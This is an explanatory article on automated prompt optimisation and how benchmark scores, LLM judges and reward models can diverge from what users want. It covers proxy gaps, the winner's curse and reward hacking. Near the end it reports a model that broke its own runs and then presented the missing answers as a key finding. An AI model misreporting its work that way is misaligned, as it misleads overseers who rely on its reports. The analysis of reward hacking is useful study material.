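# Benchmark scores as stand-ins for human preferences in automated prompt optimisation

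## How automated prompt optimisation works and what its score stands for

A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do and how to answer. In automated prompt optimisation, a program called a prompt optimiser writes that text. It proposes new versions of a prompt, tries each on a set of example inputs, scores the outputs and keeps the version that scores best. The model itself does not change, so the method works even on models that a company can use but cannot retrain. Engineers like it because small changes of wording can affect a model's performance substantially, and finding the right wording by hand is slow. DSPy is an open-source framework that includes several of these optimisers, and its *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* names Shopify and Dropbox among the users.

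An optimiser needs a single number to raise, called the target metric. What people want from a support assistant or a search tool does not come as a single number, so whoever sets up the run picks a measurable substitute, or proxy, such as the share of answers that match an answer key or a grade from another language model. Whether users end up better off depends on how well the proxy tracks what they want while the optimiser is raising the score.

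Automated prompt optimisation took shape in 2022 with APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), which had a language model infer candidate instructions from a few worked examples and kept those with the best task scores. In 2023, ProTeGi added written criticism of a prompt's failures, and OPRO gave the model earlier prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. Many optimisers have followed. According to *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), they all test each candidate prompt in fresh runs and use its score to decide whether to keep it.

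### The parts of the loop

A run starts from a prompt that someone wrote by hand, often only a line or two. The task model is the language model that follows the prompt and produces the outputs. The proposer model, usually a stronger one, writes new candidate prompts, in most methods after reading cases where the current prompt failed. Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, write the goal as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

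p* = the prompt p with the highest average of f(M(p, x)) over the items x in D

The task model M receives the prompt p and an input x, the metric f turns the output into a number, and D is a set of example inputs. No program can try every possible prompt, so each optimiser searches a small part of the possibilities. The formula represents users only through f and D.

The example items usually fall into separate sets. The proposer model reads failures from the training items, and the optimiser uses the validation items to choose the winning candidate. The optimiser never sees the held-out items, often called the test set. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the researchers split 100, 200 or 300 examples equally between training and validation, ran at most three rounds of rewriting, and used the test set only for the final evaluation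 of the chosen prompt.

### A run on a support inbox

DSPy's *Tutorial* on support emails shows the whole loop. It uses 200 messages to a facilities company called ProCare, each labelled for urgency, sentiment and the kinds of service involved. The starting prompts are one line each; the one for urgency is an instruction to read the message and determine how urgent it is. The task model is GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and the proposer model is GPT-5. The metric averages the task model's accuracy on the three types of label. The optimiser, GEPA, uses 66 emails for training and 66 for validation, and the other 68 are held out.

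In the first round, the starting prompts scored 75.6% on three training emails. GPT-5 used the results to write a page of guidance on urgency, which rated a gas smell or an active leak as high, a request for a visit within a week or two as medium, and a question about eco-friendly practices as low. The guidance seems sensible, but the task model scored 75.6% again when it used it on the same three emails, so the optimiser discarded it. The next proposal, for sentiment, introduced two labels ("mixed" and "unclear") that the program does not accept, and it also left the score unchanged.

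By round 39 the pool held 22 candidates. The best averaged 86.3% on the validation emails, against 72.1% for the starting prompts, and on the held-out emails the score rose from 75.4% to 87.0%. The winning prompts are long and specific. One instructs the model not to inflate urgency because of a polite phrase like "prompt assistance". Another excludes questions purely about safety standards from the general inquiry category, which looks more like a convention of whoever labelled the data than common sense.

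The score went up on emails the optimiser had never seen. A wrong urgency label lowers an email's score by a third, whether the model has called a flood routine or only mixed up low and medium urgency. A missed service category lowers it by a thirtieth. Since the metric gives credit for every category the model correctly leaves out, an empty list earns 90% of the category score on an email that belongs in one category out of ten. These weights come from a few lines of demonstration code and are fine for that purpose, but a dispatcher at ProCare would probably choose others.

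### How three optimisers search

GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad recur throughout the experimental literature. They differ mainly in how they use what each trial reveals.

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, comes from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. It treats prompts as a population that evolves, with a language model writing the mutations:

1. Score the starting prompt on every validation item and put it in a pool of candidates.
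2. Pick a candidate from the pool to improve.
3. Run it on a small batch of training items (three by default in DSPy) and save the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback the metric can supply, such as a compiler error or the correct label.
4. Show all this to the proposer model, which works out which parts of the prompt led to the failures and writes a revision.
5. Run the revision on the same batch. Drop it unless the score improves; otherwise add it to the pool and score it on every validation item.
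6. When the budget runs out, return the candidate with the highest average on the validation items.

The "Pareto" part concerns how GEPA chooses which prompt to improve in step 2. For each validation item, GEPA finds the candidates with the best score. It discards any candidate that another one matches or beats on every item, then draws at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on more items. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it solves a few items that the others fail. A search that always improves the current leader tends to get stuck on one early idea. With Qwen3 8B as the task model, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.4 points across four benchmarks with GEPA's rule and 6.1 points when the search always built on the leader.

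GEPA's Pareto set holds prompts that trade performance on one validation item against performance on another, all under the same metric. Keeping a variety of these prompts therefore does nothing for a quality that the metric leaves out. The name can mislead because a Pareto set usually holds options that trade one quality against another, such as price against speed.

MIPROv2 descends from MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues designed for systems that chain several prompts together (*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, 2024). According to DSPy, the current version works in three stages. First, the optimiser runs training items through the system and keeps those with correct outputs as worked examples for use in prompts. Second, the proposer model writes a batch of candidate instructions, using a summary of the data, a summary of the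 program, some of the worked examples and a randomly chosen tip such as "be creative" or "be concise". Third, the optimiser searches for the best combination of instructions and examples, though there may be far too many combinations to test them all.

MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimisation to search for the best combination of instructions and examples. It builds a lightweight statistical model that predicts from the trials so far which combinations are likely to score well, then tries a promising one. Each trial covers 35 validation items by default, and at intervals MIPROv2 uses the full validation set to test the combination with the best average so far. The drawback, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge, is that the search chooses only among its initial proposals and cannot use the trial results to improve their wording. MIPROv2 uses the metric both to select which outputs are good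 enough to serve as examples and, later, to pick the final prompt, so a flaw in the metric can put a bad output into the prompt as an example to follow.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) borrows its terms from neural network training, where a gradient is a set of numbers used to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. TextGrad replaces the numbers with written criticism. The task model answers a question and an evaluator assesses the answer. A language model then explains how the answer should have been better, and another call uses that criticism to explain how the prompt should change to improve the answer. A last call rewrites the prompt. The method uses no calculus, and the paper presents the gradient as a metaphor.

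In the prompt experiments, GPT-4o supplied the criticism and GPT-3.5 was the task model. Each run had 12 rounds of three questions. After each round, the rewritten prompt replaced the old one only if it scored higher on the validation set. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on an object-counting task and from 72.9% to 81.1% on grade-school mathematics problems.

The loop may be optional. Singh and colleagues, at Microsoft, gave an off-the-shelf coding agent a fixed collection of transcripts and asked it to write a better prompt in one pass, which cost about $1.60. The agent wrote code to count failures across the collection, read the informative cases and drafted rules. When every method could learn only from the same transcripts, the agent's prompts raised accuracy by an average of 16.6 points over four benchmarks, compared with 10.9 for GEPA. No candidate prompt had to pass a scoring test.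 But the agent still used the scores in the transcripts to tell success from failure, so a poor metric could mislead it too.

### What the number can be

The simplest target metric is exact match, which checks whether the output equals the reference answer. DSPy's developers recommend this sort of measure for classification and short factual answers, where it is easy to compute and hard to dispute. It measures nothing besides the answer. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) built a test case around this limitation. Their starting prompt asks for an answer in a fixed data format with no other text, the titles of the supporting paragraphs, the word UNANSWERABLE when the text does not contain the answer, and no more than 20 words. The optimiser's metric scored whether the answer was correct. The rest are unscored requirements, which are things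 the prompt or the user asks for that the target metric does not measure.

A programmatic check is code that tests a verifiable property, such as the number of words or the presence of a heading. It can cover requirements that exact match ignores, as long as someone can write the test. DSPy's *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization*, a teaching example about haiku, uses the rule that a poem should evoke its season without naming it. The code gives zero if the season's name appears and full marks otherwise, even to a shopping list or a blank page. Real checks are usually stricter than this deliberately simple example, but code of this kind can only test a property's outward signs.

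Summaries and translations have no single right wording, so a common choice is to score them by their overlap with a reference text. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that the output shares with a human-written version, so a faithful paraphrase scores badly. For this reason, the software company Explosion replaced ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words, with BERTScore in a medical summarisation project. BERTScore compares numerical representations of meaning, which helps with synonyms, but it still measures closeness to one reference, and a reader might have preferred a different summary.

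An LLM judge is a language model that grades outputs against written criteria. It can assess tone, relevance or reasoning, which no short piece of code can do. Dropbox's *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* describes judges that grade all the steps a chat agent takes as well as its final reply. But a judge's grades depend on how it interprets the criteria, and they reflect any preference it has for length or polish that users do not share. Someone also has to decide how to combine several grades into one score. *Textual User Taste* (2026) reports on seven versions of a prompt that writes profiles of users for a recommender system. The longest version scored best on factuality and coherence, while a shorter one scored best on specificity, so which of the two is better depends on how the engineers weight the grades. Reward models, which learn from people's past judgements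 to predict a score, have a similar problem because their scores depend on whose judgements they learned from.

In pairwise comparison, a human or machine judge picks the better of two outputs. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) build an optimiser on such comparisons, arguing that they give a more reliable signal than absolute scores. But a comparison doesn't show how much better the winner is or whether either output is useful.

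### What users can prefer

"User preference", like "score", can refer to several things. Suppose a customer asks a support assistant about a leak and requests an answer in two sentences, which is a stated requirement. Shown two replies, she makes a choice between outputs and picks the warmer one, even though it ignores that requirement. She then gives it a rating of four stars out of five. A week later the leak is back, and she says in a survey that she is unhappy with the service. Had she known that the warmer reply's advice on the stopcock was wrong, she would have picked the other one, and that is her considered judgement. Each of these is evidence of what she wants, but an optimiser that raised her star ratings could lower her satisfaction a week later.

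The score also depends on whose preferences are counted. A customer wants a leak fixed, the support staff want tickets that reach the right team, and the company wants replies that don't promise what it can't deliver. Customers also differ among themselves, since some like detail and others find it tiresome. A target metric usually averages these preferences. Suppose that under one prompt 60% of users rate the replies 4 and the rest rate them 2, while under another everyone rates them 3. The averages are 3.2 and 3.0, so the optimiser keeps the first prompt, although 40% of users would be better off with the second. This may be the right trade-off, but it results from averaging the ratings, not from anyone deciding to favour the majority.

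An average score can also hide differences between prompts. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, tried to optimise a prompt on 30 competition mathematics questions without success, although better prompts did help on some of the questions individually. A prompt that helped on one question could hurt on another, so the effects cancelled out across the set and good and bad prompts scored about the same. The study averaged over questions rather than people, but averaging over users who want opposite things would hide differences in the same way.

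### Omission, misjudgement and overfitting

A single score can rank outputs exactly as a task requires, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, and raising such a score does no harm. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is therefore too sweeping as a description of prompt optimisation. When a rising score does mislead, the cause is usually one of three failures, each of which needs a different remedy.

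A score fails by omission when it leaves out something users want. The ProCare metric checks only labels, so a prompt that produced correct labels with baffling explanations would lose no points. An optimiser may damage an unscored requirement, leave it unchanged or even improve it by accident, but the score will not reflect any damage.

Misjudgement occurs when a score is meant to measure the right thing but measures it wrongly. Wahi, whose formal notion of proxy error covers both omissions and wrong assessments, gives the example of a scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness. A prompt optimiser can raise this score by adding one instruction to elaborate. Raising a score through such a flaw, without doing the task any better, is called reward hacking. It can happen without any intent on the program's part, because the program only has to keep whatever scores highest.

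Overfitting, a gain on the tuning items that shrinks or vanishes on new ones, is likely when the tuning set is small. Singh and colleagues used test sets of 40 to 50 items, which give a single accuracy figure a standard error of about 7 points. An optimiser that compares twenty candidates on a validation set of that size will tend to pick one whose score is partly luck. DSPy's version of GEPA warns users who supply no separate validation set, because the search then fits its prompts to the training items.

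Testing on held-out items is the standard protection, and it works against overfitting but not against omission or misjudgement if the same metric grades those items. The ProCare prompts kept most of their gain on 68 new emails (11.6 points, against 14.2 on the validation emails), but that result doesn't show whether they improved on anything a dispatcher cares about.

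## Why selecting on an imperfect score can mislead

The true value of a prompt is how good its outputs are, on average, for the people who receive them. Its score is also an average, but of whatever the target metric measures. Wahi sets out a notation for the two averages and the difference between them. For a prompt p:

- J(p), the expected true value, is the average of R(x, y).
- Ĵ(p), the expected proxy value, is the average of R̂(x, y).
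- g(p) = Ĵ(p) − J(p) is the proxy gap.

The averages are over the inputs x that users send and the outputs y that the task model writes under p. R is an output's true value, and R̂ is its score on the metric. A positive gap means that the score overstates the prompt's quality. The subtraction only makes sense if R and R̂ use the same scale. Nobody can observe R directly, so researchers approximate it with expert review or a separate set of tests.

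Now suppose the optimiser replaces prompt p with prompt q. It follows from the definitions that

J(q) − J(p) = [Ĵ(q) − Ĵ(p)] − [g(q) − g(p)]

The true gain is the score gain minus the growth in the gap. A judge that awards every answer 10 points too many has a large gap, but it cancels because it is the same for both prompts. A judge that scores answers to difficult emails too low and answers to easy ones too high also does no harm, provided its error on each email is the same for both prompts. The comparison becomes misleading when the error varies with the prompt. If q raises the score by 6 points and the gap by 8, users are 2 points worse off even though the log shows a 6-point improvement.

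The optimiser only estimates Ĵ, by averaging over a limited number of validation items. The choice of items therefore adds random error to any bias in the metric, and the two do different kinds of damage.

### Selection on noise

Suppose an optimiser has 20 candidate prompts whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each score also contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points, about what a test on 100 pass-or-fail items gives when accuracy is near 80%. Quality and error both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), and the optimiser keeps the top scorer. Four steps show how far the winner stands above the average candidate:

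1. Quality and error are independent, so their variances add: 2² + 4² = 20. The scores have a standard deviation of √20, or 4.47 points.
2. The highest of n normal draws lies on average about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean, a formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. For n = 20 this is 1.867, so the winner's expected lead in score is 1.867 × 4.47 = 8.35 points.
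3. Quality supplies 4 of the 20 units of variance in the scores. With normal variables, that share is also the slope of the best prediction, so a candidate that scores s points above average is on average 0.2 × s points better than average.
4. The winner's expected lead in true quality is therefore 0.2 × 8.35 = 1.67 points.

The score shows a gain of about 8.4 points, of which 1.7 are real and the rest luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. The same arithmetic shows what happens with more candidates or less error:

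| Candidates | Standard deviation of error | Expected score gain | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 14.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 2 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

If the error comes only from random sampling of validation items, halving it takes four times as many items. Reducing the error lowers the reported gain but raises the true gain, so a run that reports a smaller gain than another may have found the better prompt.

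The true gain is positive in every row. Noise of this kind reduces the benefit of selection, but it doesn't make the winner worse than the average candidate. However, the average candidate may be worse than the prompt already in use. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every candidate on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the prompt they would replace. If the average candidate is 3 points worse than the current prompt, the winner of the 20 appears, on average, 5.4 points better than the current prompt but is actually 1.3 points worse.

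Accepting only candidates that score higher than the current prompt can still make the prompt worse. Suppose a candidate is truly 4 points worse, and the measured difference has an error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The candidate will outscore the current prompt about one time in six, with an average measured gain of about 2 points. Hu and Tang prove that if all candidates are equally harmful and every round uses fresh test items, quality drifts downwards even though every accepted change shows a measured gain. The theorem doesn't cover most optimisers, because they reuse the same validation items. With reused items, a lucky score for the current prompt means later candidates need a higher score to replace it, which may keep out some harmful changes and some good ones.

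The example assumes that each candidate's error is independent. But all candidates face the same items, so an unusually easy set raises every score. Hu and Tang separate this shared error, which cancels when the optimiser ranks candidates, from the candidate-specific error that causes the winner's curse. They tested the formula on real prompts, using some of the 600 items to pick a winner and the rest to measure what share of its lead remained. Across nine settings, the predicted share was off by 0.064 on average, and by 0.034 when they replaced the bell curve with the actual spread of candidate quality. The bell curve is a simplification because some rewrites are catastrophically bad, but the formula describes real prompt selection fairly well.

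### A score that leaves something out

Suppose the metric for a support assistant counts the useful points that a reply covers. Call this number c. Customers value each point too, but a longer reply takes more of their time and buries the advice they need, at a cost of c²/10:

score = c

value to users = c − c²/10

The value changes at a rate of 1 − c/5, so it peaks at 2.5 when c = 5. It falls to 1.6 at c = 8 and to zero at c = 10, the same as for an empty reply, even though the score keeps rising. The proxy gap here is c²/10. Users lose value when this gap grows faster than the score, which happens past c = 5.

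Chance plays no part in this example, so ten times as many validation emails would change nothing, and a held-out test with the same metric would confirm a perfect 10. The optimiser's starting point matters a good deal. Between c = 0 and c = 5, each improvement in the score benefits users, so an optimiser that ran out of budget at c = 4 would look like a success, but one that started from a prompt at c = 6 would do harm from its first step.

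Checking the metric against people's opinions beforehand might not reveal the problem. If the existing replies are spread evenly from 0 to 4 points, the correlation between score and value is 0.98. An engineer would reasonably trust the metric on that evidence, but the optimiser will produce replies unlike any of those checked.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a similar result for someone choosing the level of a treatment from past data. The real outcome peaks at an intermediate level, but the fitted model leads the decision-maker to choose the maximum, where the real outcome is zero. In one version, the model predicts three-quarters of the best achievable outcome at that level. This happens even though the model is accurate on past data, the treatments in that data were assigned at random, and separate samples are used for fitting and evaluation.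 The theorem concerns a constructed case, so it shows that these safeguards can fail but not how often they do.

### Reward-model overoptimisation

Researchers encountered this problem in model training before prompt optimisers became common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it for two ways of optimising for a reward model's score. Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce outputs that score well.

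Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose at first, then peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. This last stage, when the proxy score keeps improving but what it stands for gets worse, is called overoptimisation.

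Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from where it started, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula is the same parabola as the value of coverage above. The researchers chose the formula using experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so gold scores declined more gently.

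Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because this was true of its training examples. Noise alone doesn't explain the decline, because the expected true reward keeps rising with the score under the variance split they derive, which is the same as in step 3 above. The experiments didn't separate the causes, so their attribution is an interpretation of the curves.

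The curves show one model's scores diverging from another's, so they leave out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want, a limitation the paper acknowledges. That mismatch could make the real decline come earlier, though the study gives no way to tell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But it measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the outputs, so a model again stood in for people. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, which suggests that the exact formula matters less than the overall pattern of quality rising and then falling.

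More preference data allows more optimisation, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as choosing among normal draws using M pairwise comparisons, much like the noise example. They prove that the true gain can't exceed σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence allowed from the starting behaviour and p is the share of responses relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), allowing more divergence doesn't raise the bound. They also trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as true quality. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, though for the smallest proxy log M itself fitted almost as well.

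### Other shapes of curve

A hump is only one possibility. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study best-of-n and related methods that sample outputs and select by proxy score. They describe four patterns as selection gets stronger:

- True quality rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls.
- It falls and then rises.
- It falls from the start.

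Stronger selection on a proxy score keeps improving true quality if the outputs the proxy ranks near the top are the best ones. If the best outputs rank somewhat lower, true quality peaks and then declines as selection gets stronger.

The paper's abstract calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods, but its theorem states only that true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. That allows quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise. The theorem is also stated for any bounded measure of quality, when it needs a further restriction. For example, if an output that outscores a share u of all outputs has quality 1 + sin(ln(−ln u)), the average quality under best-of-n rises and falls indefinitely as n grows. The theorem's conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking.

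One experiment shows how a small flaw in a proxy can matter a great deal. It used 60,000 responses to a single request and a proxy that agreed with the true reward except on the top-scoring 5%, where the relationship was reversed. The highest-scoring of 50 random responses comes from that 5% about 92% of the time, so selection usually picks a response the proxy misjudges. Choosing less aggressively among the samples raised the true reward by about 10%. A second experiment used a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward. With some proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as selection became stronger. With proxies that disagreed with the reward model from the start, it was best not to select at all.

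### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer a general account of why scores go wrong, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. What people want from an output depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and an evaluator compresses them into one number. Different outputs can then receive the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may be worth the same to a checker that looks only at the final answer. The hypothesis combines three processes:

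- Compression creates blind spots, where true value drops and the score stays high.
- Amplification happens when optimisation makes outputs in those blind spots more common.
- Co-adaptation happens when the evaluator and the system it evaluates change in response to each other, and their shared blind spots persist.

In prompt optimisation, compression is choosing the target metric, and amplification is searching for prompts that score well on it. Co-adaptation begins when engineers fix the judge after a bad run and start again. Wahi distinguishes this from repeatedly optimising against an unchanged judge, because a defence against one may not work against the other.

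The hypothesis is a useful way to organise a large literature, but it isn't a theorem. A compressed score can still rank outputs correctly, and if a valid proof and a fabricated one score equally, optimisation doesn't favour the fabricated one. The argument therefore depends on Wang and colleagues' further claim that fabricating often takes less effort than doing the work, which is probably true of many tasks but has to be shown for each one. They go too far in calling the eventual decline in quality "a structural guarantee", since optimising a score with a constant error causes no such decline. Wang and colleagues also subtract the proxy from the true value, so their gap has the opposite sign to Wahi's.

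### Weights, selection and prompts

Training changes a model's weights, selection chooses among its outputs, and prompt optimisation changes the text it reads. Wahi argues that all three can exploit the same flaw in a scorer. For example, if a judge overrates length, training can make the model wordier, selection can keep its wordiest outputs, and prompt optimisation can favour prompts that produce longer answers.

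Prompts have a clear advantage over model weights because people can read them, whereas nobody can inspect a change in billions of weights the same way. A reviewer can spot a copied test question or an instruction that changes the output format, compare two versions line by line, and restore the old one. But the reviewer may still misjudge an edit's effect, even after understanding every word of it.

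A bad instruction in a shared prompt also affects every later input until someone removes it, whereas a bad answer from one best-of-n call does not affect the next call. This kind of lasting effect could occur in the production case Wahi cites, where a prompt had picked up its judge's preferred vocabulary. The methods can also compound each other's flaws. A prompt can make a flawed kind of answer more common, and selection then favours it. If the selected answers become training data, the flaw ends up in the model's weights.

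The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Adding "Reply only in Latin" changes every output, while adding a page of advice that the model already follows may change almost nothing. Caps on editing also restrict changes to the prompt less than they appear to, because a single edit can replace a large block of text, many small edits add up over a run, and even a short rule can contain a test answer.

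Limits on behaviour, by contrast, come with a guarantee. If the metric's error on any single output lies within a range of width W, the proxy gap can't grow by more than W√(KL/2). With true value and score both between 0 and 1, W is at most 2, so a KL divergence of 0.02 allows the gap to grow by at most 0.2. The guarantee soon becomes useless as the KL divergence increases. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2.05 when n is 20. The bound then allows the gap to grow by 2.02, which is more than the maximum possible growth of 2. A cap on edits provides no such guarantee, because it doesn't limit the KL divergence. Wahi calls the analogy between an edit cap and a KL penalty useful but incomplete.

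The earlier results carry over to prompts to different degrees. The equation for the proxy gap holds for any prompt and any metric. The noise formula is a theorem given its assumptions, and Hu and Tang tested it on prompts. Gao and colleagues measured their curves on training and selection, so applying them to prompts is an analogy. Extending the theorem of Khalaf and colleagues to prompts is also an analogy, because the theorem requires a single parameter that moves outputs steadily towards higher proxy scores. A prompt optimiser moves from one text to another, and nothing ensures that each revision shifts the outputs steadily in that direction.

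### Whether weaker optimisation is safer

Optimising a flawed score less strongly is safer in one sense. Wahi proves that if one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its largest possible proxy gap is at least as big. But a given search may never find the behaviour with the largest gap. The theorem also applies only when one method's range of behaviours contains the other's, and a smaller distance from the starting point doesn't establish that.

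Wahi's counterexample uses three possible outputs, all worthless and equally likely at the start. The score wrongly gives the second one full marks, so the gap between expected score and expected true value starts at 1/3. Method A can keep the starting probabilities or change them to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. Method B can keep them or change them to 1/3, 0.4 and 4/15. A's change is much larger, with a KL divergence of 0.280 against 0.013 for B, but it makes the overrated output less likely and shrinks the gap to 0.15. B's change raises the gap to 0.4. How far a method can move the probabilities therefore doesn't determine how large a gap it can reach. Because every output is worthless, though, no choice in this example lowers the true value.

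A second illustration does involve losses. It has five outputs, a to e, with true values of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The average true value at the start is 0.3085. One proxy overrates d and e, which are poor and initially rare. Another overrates a, which is worthless and already makes up half of all outputs. Wahi compares a flexible method that can shift probability among all five outputs, best-of-n, and a bounded method with one limited dial, which serves as a simplified prompt optimiser. At their strongest settings, the average true values are:

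| Method | Proxy overrates rare outputs | Proxy overrates a common output |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Best-of-n | about 0.100 | about 0 |
| Bounded | 0.603 | 0.042 |

With the first proxy, weaker optimisation is safer. The flexible method and best-of-n improve to about 0.67 and 0.68 respectively, then get worse as optimisation continues. The bounded method keeps most of its gain because it can't concentrate on the rare bad outputs.

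With the second proxy, the bounded method destroys most of the value users had and leaves them with less than the flexible method does. The flexible method also reaches a higher score, 0.895 against 0.870. It can raise the share of a while keeping some of c, which is both good and highly rated. The bounded method can adjust only one setting, and moving it towards a moves it away from c. These are exact calculations on five invented outputs, with no language model involved. They prove that a weaker optimiser can do more damage, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

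## How closely fixed scores match what people prefer

How much harm an imperfect score does depends on where it departs from people's preferences, which can only be found by measurement. Most of the available studies compare scores with people's choices on outputs that nobody has optimised, so they describe a metric at the start of a run. Some researchers test whether a benchmark ranks models in the order people would, and others test whether a judge picks the same reply as a reader. The requirement for prompt optimisation is slightly different, because the metric must rank two prompts for the same model as people would.

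### Benchmarks and ratings across models

The most encouraging results come from *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025), which compared the scores of four Llama 2 chat models on 160 standard benchmarks with the preferences of 2,104 paid annotators. The models had 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Annotators read a model's reply next to one from GPT-3.5 and marked which they preferred on a seven-point scale. They judged replies to 11,291 single requests, such as how to make minestrone soup, and in 2,081 longer conversations, with at least three people judging each pair. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings, including multiple-choice tests of school science and common sense that don't resemble a chat.

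The main exception was safety, where models with better benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings on requests designed to draw out harmful or dishonest replies. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break the rules more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor. Ratings for help with language (such as making a sentence friendlier) and for open question answering did not correlate with most benchmarks, which is odd because some of the benchmarks test question answering.

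Each of these correlations, though, is calculated from only four points. When two unrelated quantities follow the normal distribution, their correlation over four points is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it exceeds 0.9 one time in twenty by chance. The four models are also one design at four sizes, and any two measures that improve with size will correlate. The 8,800 correlations between benchmarks and types of rating all use the same four models, so having so many adds little evidence.

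Schaeffer and colleagues also find that three underlying dimensions account for the whole table of correlations, and they interpret these as a general ability plus subtler skills. But four models can't yield more than three dimensions, because once the average is subtracted from four scores, only three of them are free to vary. They also fitted a regression to three of the models and used it to predict people's ratings of the fourth. The predictions were close, but the regression had about 150 inputs and only three data points, and the researchers caution against over-interpreting it.

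The study gives some reason to think that benchmark scores can separate much better models from much worse ones roughly as people would. But prompt optimisers rarely compare models that differ so much in quality. Their candidate prompts all run on the same task model, and the responses differ in things like format, length, tone and how often the model refuses. A benchmark that tracks general ability may be no help in choosing between them.

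Choosing between two strong models is closer to the optimiser's problem. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also grades models by hand on its own office work, against the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026) tested six models this way in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% under hand grading, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

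The index matched task results better a month earlier. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the previous pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166. That round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so one or two could shift an average by several points. Epoch had also dropped a chart-drawing task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right, so the remaining tasks were ones that models still fail. Two pairs are too few to tell how often models with tied index scores really differ, but the November pair suggests that they can.

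A benchmark could miss these failures if it only checked automatically for a complete chart or a finished report. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's house style, and it produced a chart with so much information that it communicated very little. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test. In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, which are also the easiest to turn into a benchmark.

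### How much written criteria capture

One might expect a judge with a detailed list of criteria to catch a cluttered chart. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how far such lists can go. They collected choices that people had already made in seven fields: papers that a conference accepted, stories that readers upvoted, public comments that a government agency answered, and so on. The collection holds 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, which they divided into 42 prediction tasks. For each task they trained three models to predict people's choices:

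- The program model uses only checks that code can run, such as whether a software change makes failing tests pass.
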